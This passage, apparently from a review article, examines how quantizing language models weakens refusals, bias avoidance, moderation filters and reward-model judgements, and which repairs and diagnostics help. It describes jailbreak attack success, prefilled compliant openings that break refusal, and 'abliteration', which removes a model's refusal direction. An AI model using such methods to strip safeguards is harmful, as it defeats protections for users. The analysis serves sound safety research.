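| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | Generation | 42.6% | 23.2% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | Generation | 41.5% | 9.2% |

The model's TruthfulQA score rose by 3.0 points while its HumanEval score fell by 32.3. The model probably did not become more truthful, since it could hardly finish a sentence. On TruthfulQA it only had to rank prewritten answers, and a slight shift in that ranking raised its score.

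Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the contrast to the collapse of coherent generation. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two groups of tests also contain different questions. One wrong symbol can make a program fail, and no option-scored test is that strict. Guessing also raises the option scores. GPQA questions have four options, so the original model scored only 6 points above chance and the build less than 1. The 5-point fall therefore removed most of the model's measurable ability. Wang and Bagci's experiments are a fairer test of the same contrast because they kept the question fixed.

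Multiple-choice scores can also fall at 4 bits. Twagirayezu and Mitra found losses between zero and 19.7% under GPTQ. BioMistral-7B, a model further trained on medical text, lost the most, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was among the most robust.

Option scoring can also exaggerate damage. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on SafetyBench, about as low as the broken Gemma. But the accuracy of its written answers to the English MBBQ questions fell by only 2.2 points, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 1.0. A build that had lost its knowledge could not have answered that well. Perhaps rounding disturbed the probabilities of the answer letters at the one position used for scoring, or the run was faulty. An operator who saw only the SafetyBench score would have rejected a usable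 build.

### What happens to "unknown" answers

Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer. For example, a story might mention an old man and a young man, followed by the question of which one was forgetful. The right answer is that nobody can tell. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) put 12,148 such questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, five times each. They used the system prompt to instruct the models to reply with a single letter.

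The share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Rath and Maliakkal also counted the questions on which a model never gave the stereotyped answer at 16 bits but gave it at least once after quantization.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
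| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |

The jump at 3 bits is far larger than the changes at 8 bits, which give a rough idea of the noise. Perplexity was a misleading way to compare the two 7B models, since Mistral changed more answers than Qwen even though its perplexity rose less. According to the paper's abstract, perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but the paper's table lists rises of 2.8% to 10.5%.

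Rath and Maliakkal conclude that rounding removes the caution that models learned in training and returns them to older stereotypes. Their averages only partly support this. Each question has three possible answers: the stereotyped group, the other group and "unknown". "Unknown" answers fell by 13.3 points. If both averages cover the same replies, answers naming the other group rose from 6.1% to 12.7%, so the drop in "unknown" answers was split almost equally between the two groups. This looks more like guessing than a return to prejudice.

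It is also not clearly a failure to follow instructions. The models had to answer with a letter, and a wrong letter is an error in content, not format. However, they could write at most five tokens, and when the parser found no clear answer, it took the first valid letter. A reply that began "A definite answer" could have counted as option A. Such misreadings would usually turn an "unknown" into the name of a group, so some of the apparent bias could come from badly formatted replies. Rath and Maliakkal warn that they did not report parsing failures at each precision.

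The effect of quantization on biased answers varies between models. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the share of biased answers by 3.2 points in Qwen3-1.7B and lowered it by 1.8 points in Qwen3-8B. One 8-bit method lowered it by 15.1 points in SmolLM2-1.7B with little change in accuracy. A model can also give fewer biased answers by answering "unknown" when the text contains the answer, so a lower share does not necessarily mean the model is fairer.

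### Stereotypes that short tests miss

Ferrara argues in the August 2026 article that safety tests use the wrong kind of exchange. They mostly use short ones in which a model refuses or picks an option, while users often ask open questions. In one of Ferrara's prompts, a landlord has late-paying tenants, including students and middle-aged people. The landlord does not ask for a generalisation about either group, but a model may offer one.

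*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested builds of Qwen3.6-27B down to 1.13 bits per weight. At every quantized precision, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions. But on 320 open-ended prompts in eight languages, Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, found that the model volunteered stereotypes in 23.8% of answers at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit.

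This is good evidence that short tests miss a common fault, but not that quantization causes it. All three rates come from quantized builds, and with 320 prompts a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. A smaller judge model from the same family as the tested model detected a steady rise, from 4.2% to 7.8%, but it missed most of the stereotypes that Claude detected. Ferrara treats the rise as provisional. The article also claims that compression does most of its damage in long, open-ended answers, which goes beyond these results.

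The BBQ scores are more informative about heavy quantization. A 27B model at about one bit per weight still did not guess, while Rath and Maliakkal's 4B to 7B models often guessed when quantized to 3 bits. The difference may be due to model size, or to the quantization method, since the 1-bit build keeps its main components at the same low precision instead of leaving some higher. Ferrara also suspects that BBQ questions may have leaked into the training data, in which case the model could recognise them.

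### Filters built to keep their form

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a small moderation model that Meta's developers made almost incapable of answering with a paragraph. They started from Llama 3.2 1B and cut it from 16 blocks of layers to 12. They then used quantization-aware training, fine-tuning the model on labelled conversations while rounding its weights to 4 bits at every step, so that it learned to give the right labels despite the rounding. They also trained it to imitate a larger Llama Guard, which added 1.3 points to its F1 score, a measure that combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were justified.

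The developers also shortened the list of tokens the model could write from about 128,000 to 20. The remaining tokens are "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14 for the categories of harm, and a few symbols needed to format and end the answer. The model could in theory put these in the wrong order, but it can't produce explanations, caveats or lectures, so nearly all its possible errors are wrong labels.

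In English, the compressed filter did slightly better than the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B, with an F1 score of 0.904 against 0.899. Results in other languages were mixed. In the paper's table, it matched or beat the larger filter in four of eight, although the count given in the text is five. The share of harmless content that it flagged rose from 1.2% to 7.2% in French and from 6.0% to 13.5% in German, so a valid output of "unsafe" can still block a harmless message. The developers combined pruning, rounding and retraining, so these results don't isolate the effect of rounding.

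*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a newer filter, a 14B moderation model compressed after training with GPTQ, an ordinary quantization method. Compression cut the model's memory use by a factor of 4.2, and the paper reports that the model kept over 98% of its benchmark accuracy. That figure doesn't show whether the new errors were missed harms or false alarms. Both filters run at roughly 4 bits, so these results don't show how a moderation model behaves at 2 or 3 bits.

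### Quantized judges and close calls

Some classifiers, such as reward models, always return a single number, so they can't fail to follow a format instruction. A reward model's number rates the quality of a reply to a prompt. Developers use these ratings to train chat models and to choose the best of several replies. If rounding changes which of two replies gets the higher rating, the change must have another cause.

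Shewale and colleagues quantized eight reward models to 4 bits and tested them on 2,985 pairs of better and worse replies. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of the decisions changed. In one 1B model, 119 decisions changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.03 points because 60 became wrong and 59 became right.

They explain this with a simple model. Let m be the gap between the two replies' scores in the original and σ the typical size of the error that rounding adds to the gap. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, then

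P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A decision whose gap equals σ flips 16% of the time, and one whose gap is twice σ flips 2% of the time. Rounding therefore mostly changes close calls. In the Qwen3 reward models rounded to NF4, a common 4-bit format, 24.9% of the 0.6B model's decisions lay within 2σ of a tie, but only 7.0% of the 8B model's did. The formula somewhat overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and method.

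The same explanation should apply to moderation. A small rounding error may change a filter's label for a message it scores as only slightly more likely to be harmful than not, but not its label for a plain threat. The filter would then make more errors without any loss of instruction-following or any invalid outputs.

The formula fits language models used as judges less well. With option scoring, 4-bit rounding changed 4.8% to 8.0% of the verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Round-to-nearest changed 37.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts, more than the 23.6% the formula predicted, because many decisions that had not been close also flipped. Rounding evidently harmed this judge more than a little added noise would have, but option scoring forces a choice between "A" and "B", so we can't tell from these errors whether the judge would still have written a valid verdict.

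## What changes inside the model and what repairs restore

A flipped verdict or a lost refusal shows that rounding has disturbed the model, but rarely shows where. To find out, some researchers compare the quantized model's internal states with the original's. Others deliberately alter the weights and see which behaviours change.

### A weaker signal or a broken computation

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B when it recalls a fact. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its next token. The original model completed 7,777 of them correctly. Of those, a 4-bit GPTQ version missed 2,116 and a 2-bit GPTQ one missed practically all.

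When the 4-bit build made an error, the right answer had usually dropped a few ranks but was still among the five most probable tokens. In the 2-bit build's errors, the right answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model wrote common tokens such as "the" or a full stop.

To test whether the later layers still worked, Zhou and colleagues copied part of the original model's internal state into each build. They used the state at the last token of the sentence's subject ("France"), where models retrieve facts about it. This correction markedly raised the 4-bit build's probability for the right answer, so its remaining layers could still use good information. The correction had no effect on the 2-bit build.

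Other parts of the 2-bit build had also stopped working. In every layer, its attention spread thinly across the text, whereas the original's concentrates on a few earlier tokens. More than 30% of the gates that switch neurons on and off had the wrong sign, and the most active neurons were mostly different from the original's. Zhou and colleagues call the 4-bit failure signal degradation and the 2-bit failure computation collapse.

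Rounding just a few layers to 2 bits is enough to cause collapse. The researchers tested the original model on facts that the 4-bit build still got right. Rounding only the first of the original's 32 layers to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 65%, and rounding only the first six cut it to 2.5%.

These experiments tested factual recall, so only part of the result applies to instruction-following. If a model's early layers destroy the information in a sentence, the model can't follow an instruction in that sentence. A collapsed model should therefore lose factual accuracy, well-formed output and the ability to refuse together, which makes collapse a case of general incoherence. But not every 2-bit build has collapsed. The 2-bit vector builds that Kharinaev and colleagues tested wrote mostly coherent replies, and Bielik-11B at Q2_K gave well-formed answers with invented content. Zhou and colleagues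 also warn that the two failures are not strictly tied to bit width.

Signal degradation is harder to relate to instruction-following. The most useful evidence is an experiment that rounded one type of weight at a time to 4 bits and retested the model on the 2,116 missed facts. The model got 89.7% of them right when only the query and key weights, which determine where it attends, were rounded. That fell to 54.4% when only the value weights, which determine what it takes from the tokens it attends to, were rounded. Rounding to 4 bits therefore seems to do less harm to where the model attends than to the information it takes from those tokens.

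If the same holds for a system prompt, a 4-bit build should still attend to the operator's instructions but retrieve their content less precisely. This is a guess, because the test sentences were a few words long and contained no instructions, whereas a system prompt may be thousands of tokens back. At 2 bits, rounding only the query and key weights cut accuracy on the same facts to 48.9%.

### The refusal direction

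Researchers can also measure a trace of refusal inside the model. At each layer, the model's state is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found the refusal direction by averaging the states produced by harmful prompts, averaging those produced by harmless ones, and taking the line from one average to the other. Removing this direction from a model's states makes the model stop refusing, which is how researchers produced the "abliterated" Llama in Kharinaev and colleagues' study.

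Kadadekar computed this direction in the AWQ and GPTQ builds and compared it with the original model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in all eleven builds, which means the angle was at most about 14 degrees. This includes the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points on the phrase list.

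This is evidence that rounding to 4 bits does not destroy the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Kadadekar did not probe the llama.cpp builds, so the result does not show whether the distinction survives at 2 or 3 bits. The cosine also ignores distance, so a build could keep the direction intact even if harmful prompts no longer pushed its state far enough along that direction to trigger a refusal. And we would expect an intact direction if the refusal losses came partly from the software that ran the probed builds, as their implausible gains in text quality suggest.

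In a second probe, Kadadekar labelled as "safety-associated" the 5% of neurons in each examined layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization error was 1.39 times larger in these neurons than in the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This partly supports the claim in *MOMAT* that rounding most affects the parts of a model responsible for safety.

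However, the extra error was present in builds that still refused as well as in those that didn't, so it could not predict which builds would fail. The label is also broad, since a neuron that responds to any mention of weapons would qualify even if it had no influence on whether the model refuses. Probes of the model's certainty about its first token and of how well its confidence matched its accuracy did no better at predicting failure. The analysis included only 17 models and builds, so Kadadekar could have missed a moderate relationship.

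### Decision margins

Most of the reward-model decisions that rounding flipped were close, and a chat model's behaviour can change in the same way while its internal mechanisms stay mostly intact. The margin m of a decision is the score of the originally chosen option minus the highest score among the other options, and the decision flips when m becomes negative.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied margins in sixteen language models, in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises their result, the margin after quantization is roughly

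m′ ≈ c × m + b

where c is usually below one, so margins shrink, and the fitted line predicts how many decisions flip. Kaya adds that some kinds of decision shrink more than others. Shrinking cannot flip anything by itself, because half of a positive margin is still positive. A flip needs either a negative offset b or an error that varies from one decision to the next. Smaller margins make both more dangerous.

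*Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the same line to its own model, a small encoder that makes each decision in a single pass without writing text.

| Bits | Slope c | Offset b | Typical remaining error | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

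Quantization lowered the margins in this encoder by a nearly constant amount, with little proportional shrinkage, and the errors around the fitted line grew. For a decision with an original margin of 4, the predicted margin is 3.61 at 4 bits, nearly three times the typical error, and 2.57 at 3 bits, close to one typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the decision flips about 0.3% of the time at 4 bits and about 15% of the time at 3 bits. This increase may be why so many of the failures in refusal and classification tests appear between those two widths.

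The encoder's line predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.3 points at every bit width. In the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, zero-mean noise was enough, without any shrinking or offset. The studies differ on the form of the disturbance but agree that it causes flips mostly near ties. Between 89% and 100% of the reward models' flips fell within two noise units of a tie.

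*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found the same concentration in two decision models. The first, Clef-flash, gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and those questions accounted for 90% of the flips in its Q4_K_M build. The Q4_K_M build of the second, a 27B model, changed only 4 of the 19,233 decisions that the original made with at least 90% confidence.

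Ferrara uses margins to explain why builds of Qwen3.6-27B kept refusing harmful requests at one bit per weight but produced unprompted stereotypes in open-ended answers. Training reinforces refusal directly, so refusal should have wide margins, while no comparable training guards against stereotypes in passing remarks about students or pensioners. The explanation is plausible but risks circularity, because unless someone measures the margins beforehand, any behaviour that survives can be said to have had a wide one.

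The original model's error rate is an unreliable substitute for measuring its margins, because it counts only wrong decisions and misses correct ones that were nearly wrong. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* argues that a model with many narrow margins will already make some mistakes at full precision. But two Qwen models in that paper almost never broke the required tool format before quantization, with error rates of 0.26% and 0.38%. After quantization, the first got worse by 0.95 points and the second by only 0.09.

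There is some direct evidence for refusal. Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam (2026) measured margins on the first token of the reply and found that 4-bit rounding broke the refusals with the smallest margins at full precision. Random noise on the weights flipped fewer refusals than rounding did.

If margins decide what fails, loss of instruction-following need not cause loss of refusal. The same disturbance would cause both, and each behaviour would fail when the disturbance exceeded its margin. The margin is probably narrow for a chat model told to answer in one word, because its training favours paragraphs, and should be wide for a purpose-built filter. The hypothesis that written prohibitions fail before trained refusals would then mean that the prohibitions have narrower margins in the original model, which can be measured. None of these studies compared the two in one model.

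The offset can be very large at 3 bits. *Cross-Precision Transfer, Non-Local Context, and Capacity-Readout Boundaries of Scale Calibration* (2026) compared models' scores for the answer letters A to D on multiple-choice questions with and without the chat template. In a 3-bit model, adding the template raised A relative to B by 15.3 nats on average, which multiplies the odds by more than four million. Two versions with further calibration still had a bias of about 10 nats. A fixed bias toward certain letters accounted for 77% to 83% of the template's effect on the scores at 3 bits, compared with about 2% at full precision.

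A filter with this fault would return valid labels, but almost always the same one. It might still have the knowledge needed to label inputs correctly, hidden by a constant that the chat template's markers added to every answer. From the output, an observer would conclude that the filter still followed instructions but had lost this knowledge.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested whether such changes are a general effect of damage or depend on the particular errors from rounding, and registered the main tests before collecting the data. The study used three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit builds used round-to-nearest in groups of 64 weights.

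In one setting, Kaya started each reply to 562 harmful requests with a few compliant words and let the model continue. This shows how easily a model stops refusing once its reply has begun with compliant words. In the other setting, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the first word. Another language model judged whether the replies did what the prompt asked.

| Shift at 4 bits, in points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
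|---|---|---|---|
| Opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| No opening | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts are statistically reliable. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of replies at 4 bits, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, down from 45.0%. The judge missed many harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B. By Kaya's own labels, the model's increase was 19.4 points, although the 95% interval runs from 6.0 to 33.4.

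The simplest explanation, that quantization weakens the model and refusal declines along with everything else, does not fit the results well, because compliance moved in opposite directions in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Larger losses in general ability also did not go with larger changes in safety. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop in log-probability on harmless replies (0.038 nats per token, against 0.144 for Qwen2.5-3B) but the largest shift on jailbreaks. Among the builds of Qwen2.5-3B that still worked, one in a different 4-bit format called MXFP4 had the largest drop, 0.265 nats per token, but its rate of harmful continuations did not rise.

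In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build failed to stop at the end of its turn and went on to invent the user's next message. The ordinary 4-bit build of the same model never made this format error, yet it was more harmful than the original, while the MXFP4 build was not. If format failures caused the safety failures, the MXFP4 build should have been the more harmful of the two. The comparison covers only one kind of format failure, and replies to harmful prompts were capped at 128 tokens, compared with 512 for harmless prompts, which left less room for the error to appear.

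### The same amount of damage in a different pattern

Kaya built copies with artificial errors to separate the pattern of the rounding error from its size. W denotes the original weights, and E denotes the error that 4-bit rounding adds to them. The four weights from the earlier rounding example illustrate each version.

| Version | Formula | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
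| Original | W | −0.80 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 4-bit build | W + E | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Mirror | W − E | −0.80 | 0.32 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Half-size error | W + E/2 | −0.80 | 0.305 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Shuffled error | errors in a new order | −0.84 | 0.31 | 0.13 | −0.10 |

Kaya also made copies with Gaussian noise of the same overall size as E, and copies with double the real error. The mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian copies are all as far from the original as the 4-bit build is. If damage of that size changes refusal regardless of its form, all of them should change it in the same direction.

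| Version of the error | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, no opening |
|---|---|---|
| Real | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled and Gaussian, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half-size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random errors caused an average estimated shift close to zero, although they lowered the models' log-probabilities about as much as real rounding did, or more. Reversing the real error reversed the shift, and enlarging the error increased the shift almost in proportion. The weaker-model account cannot explain these results because it predicts that equally weakened copies behave alike.

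Zero-mean noise on the decision margins cannot explain the drop in jailbreak compliance either. Noise pushes a rate towards 50%, because more decisions cross from the larger side to the smaller one than the other way. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of the jailbreaks, so noise should have left that rate unchanged or raised it slightly, but it fell by ten points.

The evidence is clearer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama, individual random copies changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and the three shuffled copies averaged −4.8, nearly half the real shift. Neither mirrored copy differed significantly from its original, though both differed clearly from the real builds. The estimates of random damage's effect are rough because each model had only six random copies.

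Each build has a fixed pattern of rounding error, which can increase a given behaviour, decrease it or leave it unchanged. Kaya's result therefore does not mean that rounding is systematically bad for safety. Other 4-bit methods make different errors and had different effects. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B, at +4.8 points, but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B. The Q4_K_M builds showed no reliable shift in either model. These differences between builds would explain why audits of the same model produce different results, as Kadadekar's and Kaya's did for Llama-3.2-3B.

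This is compatible with the finding in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that different methods tend to have large errors on the same texts. Across 50 pairs of methods at 3 and 4 bits, the errors on a set of web pages had an average correlation of 0.82. The paper measured how large the error was on each text, and two builds with equally large errors on a prompt can still change in opposite directions, one becoming more likely to refuse it and the other more likely to answer.

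These results have mixed implications for the instruction-following hypothesis. If rounding weakened instruction-following simply by adding noise, and weaker instruction-following caused unsafe replies, the random copies should also have become less safe, but on average they did not. A particular error pattern could still weaken instruction-following, and Kaya ran no instruction-following test that would rule this out. The results also come only from 4-bit builds of small models. Doubling the error raised the harmful rate further, but a copy with twice the 4-bit error is not the same as a 3-bit build. Kaya reports that Park, Kim and Lee (2026) tested 2-bit models and found that supplied openings defeated refusal mainly in the smallest ones.

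Kaya then measured how far each prompt moved the model's state along the refusal direction, a distance that the cosine leaves out. As expected, for Qwen2.5-3B with an opening supplied, the 4-bit build's states lay 0.80 units lower than the original's, towards compliance, and the mirrored copy's lay 0.13 higher.

The position of the model's states along the refusal direction was still a poor predictor of compliance. One Gaussian copy lowered the states by 0.66 and the MXFP4 build lowered them by 0.61, but neither made the model more compliant. With no opening supplied, the 4-bit build lowered them by 1.42, and its behaviour hardly changed. In Llama-3.2-3B, the copy with double the error had the largest drop in compliance, although its states moved towards compliance. Measurements along the refusal direction seem to capture something real about refusal, but not enough to replace testing for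 it directly.

### Protecting the weights that matter most

A repair can test the hypothesis that loss of instruction-following causes safety failure if it acts directly on only one of the two abilities, instruction-following or refusal. If a repair restores refusal while instruction-following stays as poor as before, loss of instruction-following can't have been what prevented refusal. If a repair aimed only at instruction-following also restored refusal, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. The study has to measure both abilities.

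Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, measured both, in a broad sense. Their simplest repair involves no training. It gives every weight w in the original model an importance score,

importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is low when the model gives high probability to the replies in a set of sample conversations. The product estimates how much L would change if the weight were set to zero. The repair keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4.

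The table shows attack success on harmful requests under one of the six sampling settings tested. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are the study's measures of instruction-following. GPT-4 judges free-form answers in both, scoring them from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench and comparing them with a reference model's answers in AlpacaEval.

| Model | Build | Attack success | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
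| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | 25.1% | 6.65 | 71.4% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 42.4% | 6.51 | 69.4% |
| | Protected | 25.0% | 6.52 | 69.6% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | Original | 10.4% | 6.25 | 66.5% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 17.9% | 6.14 | 65.4% |
| | Protected | 11.1% | 6.19 | 66.4% |

In Llama, protection returned attack success to the original model's level, while MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores barely changed. The small decline in what those two benchmarks measure therefore did not cause the rise in harmful replies. Gemma's results are less informative because its AlpacaEval score recovered along with its safety.

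Neither benchmark tests whether the model keeps to a word limit or answers with a one-word label, so instruction-following in the narrow sense could have fallen and recovered unnoticed. The comparison with AWQ may also be unfair. The study's default setting treats 60% of the weights as critical to safety. If that setting applied here, the protected build averaged 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, and some of its recovery came from being a much larger model.

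Zhou and colleagues protected far fewer weights. In Llama-3.1-8B they kept only the first two layers at 8 bits, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight, and recovered 67.9% of the facts that the 4-bit model had missed. Amplifying the output of the layer with the most confident prediction raised this to 75.2%. These figures somewhat overstate the repair's effect, because the right answer had often scored only slightly below the chosen one, and any change to the quantized model would probably recover some of these facts. At 2 bits, the model was not restored by this protection or by an established method of compensating for rounding error. They conclude that a collapsed model needs retraining, but they did not measure refusal or instruction-following.

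### Retraining the quantized model

The main version of *Q-resafe* retrains the quantized model. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues collect one reply from the original model and one from the quantized model, then use direct preference optimization to train the quantized model to prefer the original's reply. They update only the weights that score as critical, and they quantize the corrections to keep the model small.

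They varied the share of weights that training could change, using a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat and prompts from ordinary conversations.

| Share of weights trained | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.2% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 |

Safety and MT-Bench scores both improved with training, but at different rates. Training the first 20% of weights removed two thirds of the successful attacks and raised the MT-Bench score by 0.2. Going from 60% to 100% raised the score by another 0.2 but removed almost no attacks. With 40% or more of the weights trained, the quantized models also beat the original's MT-Bench score of 6.65, so the training did more than restore what was lost to rounding. Because imitating the original's replies teaches refusal, style and instruction-following at the same time, a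 joint improvement can't show that one depends on another.

Much of the damage in this experiment probably came from fine-tuning rather than rounding. QLoRA, the quantization method with the same 42% attack success, includes a round of fine-tuning. Its 8-bit build was nearly as unsafe, at 41.7%, even though rounding to 8 bits changes a model very little.

The results at lower precision are more relevant to heavy quantization. Attack success for AQLM builds of the same model was 18.5% at 4 bits, 28.6% at 3 and 40.1% at 2. For the repaired *Q-resafe* builds, it was 1.8%, 5.9% and 12.4%. Retraining removed most of the harmful replies even at 2 bits, which is consistent with the view that badly damaged models need retraining. However, the comparison reports only attack success, which would also be low for a 2-bit model that writes nonsense.

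The rise in attack success at low precision is harder to explain as a loss of instruction-following because the test's system prompt told the model always to carry out users' instructions. Refusing meant disobeying that prompt, so a build that had only stopped following it should have given fewer harmful answers. The AQLM builds gave more, unless the evaluation counted broken replies as compliance. They had more likely lost the trained tendency to refuse despite the instruction.

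### Calibrating against the untrained model

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, try to prevent the damage during quantization. They round both the weights and the activations to 4 bits, which is much harsher than rounding the weights alone. Before rounding, they rescale and rotate the numbers in each layer to make them easier to round without changing the unrounded model's output. They have to choose which rescaling to use.

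Existing methods choose the one that keeps the build's output closest to the original's. Wee and colleagues add a second aim, to keep it away from the base model from before fine-tuning. The quantity to minimise is

loss = D(original, build) − α × D(base, build)

where D measures how far the build's next-token probabilities are from the other model's. They compute the first term on the 500 tokens that the original considers most likely, and the second on the 500 tokens whose probabilities fine-tuning changed most. Without that restriction, the build's perplexity exploded at high values of α. Calibration uses 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no harmful requests among them.

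The table compares the method with OSTQuant, which uses the same kind of rescaling without the second term. The scores are accuracy on SafetyBench.

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | With the contrastive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the new term recovered about half of the lost points, while perplexity rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41. The gain on Qwen2-7B was 0.3 points. The larger gain on Llama may be partly luck, because the reported score is the best of five and was chosen on the same benchmark used to measure the gain. The five scores were 58.6, 58.7, 58.1, 60.1 and 59.0 as α rose from 0.1 to 1.

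SafetyBench is also multiple-choice, so a model could do well on it and still answer harmful requests. Wee and colleagues did test jailbreaks on Qwen2-7B, and their build resisted them better than the alternatives did. But their main experiments don't measure instruction-following, only perplexity and accuracy on tests such as MMLU.

Adding one would not fully solve the problem. Fine-tuning taught these models to refuse, but also to answer a question instead of continuing it, keep to a requested format and stop when finished. The method's contrastive term pushes the quantized model away from the base model wherever the base and fine-tuned models differ, so it would protect all of these behaviors at once.

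## How to diagnose a failure in a quantized model

When a quantized model fails a safety task, a bad conversion or a scoring bug can look just like a loss of instruction-following. These faults are quick to find and would invalidate every later test, so it makes sense to check for them first.

### 1. Check the conversion and the chat template

The quantized build and the original model must receive exactly the same tokens. Sending both the same message does not guarantee this, because the chat template adds text. Among Kaya's models, Qwen2.5's template inserts a default system prompt. Llama's inserts the current date, so a test repeated a week later uses a slightly different prompt. Kaya fixed the date, sent llama.cpp the prompts as token IDs instead of text, and checked that the program processed as many tokens as it received. If the two token sequences differ, and the failure disappears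 once they match, rounding did not cause it.

The replies must also end where they should. Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message. Either the rounded weights or the software could have been at fault. To find out which, Kaya expanded the rounded weights back to 16 bits, which keeps the rounding errors but avoids the special code that runs compressed weights. The fault remained in 8.5% of replies, compared with 10.5% before, so it came from the rounded weights. MXFP4 builds of three other models never showed it, and neither did Qwen2.5-3B in four other formats.

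This fault can also mislead a judge, because the reply then contains chat markers and a second request. Kaya neutralised the markers before judging.

Expanding the weights can help diagnose other failures too. In Kaya's main 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the expanded copies reproduced the changes in harmful replies to within 1.4 and 0.5 points, so the code for compressed weights did not cause them. If the build runs in a different program from the original, the operator should run the original there too. Kaya did this for llama.cpp and found differences of 2.5 and 0.8 points between the two programs, neither significant. The same check would show how much of the drop in refusals in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds came from their different software.

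A failed conversion can usually be detected by measuring the probability that the quantized model assigns to the original model's harmless replies. Using 6 bits for some layers did not improve Kaya's broken GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B, while the AWQ build worked at the original size. The fault therefore lay in the GPTQ run on this model, and the right response is to discard the build and make another.

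### 2. Compare the build with the original on the same prompts

The comparison should include an 8-bit build, where one expects no real effect, to show how much the results vary when the model has hardly changed.

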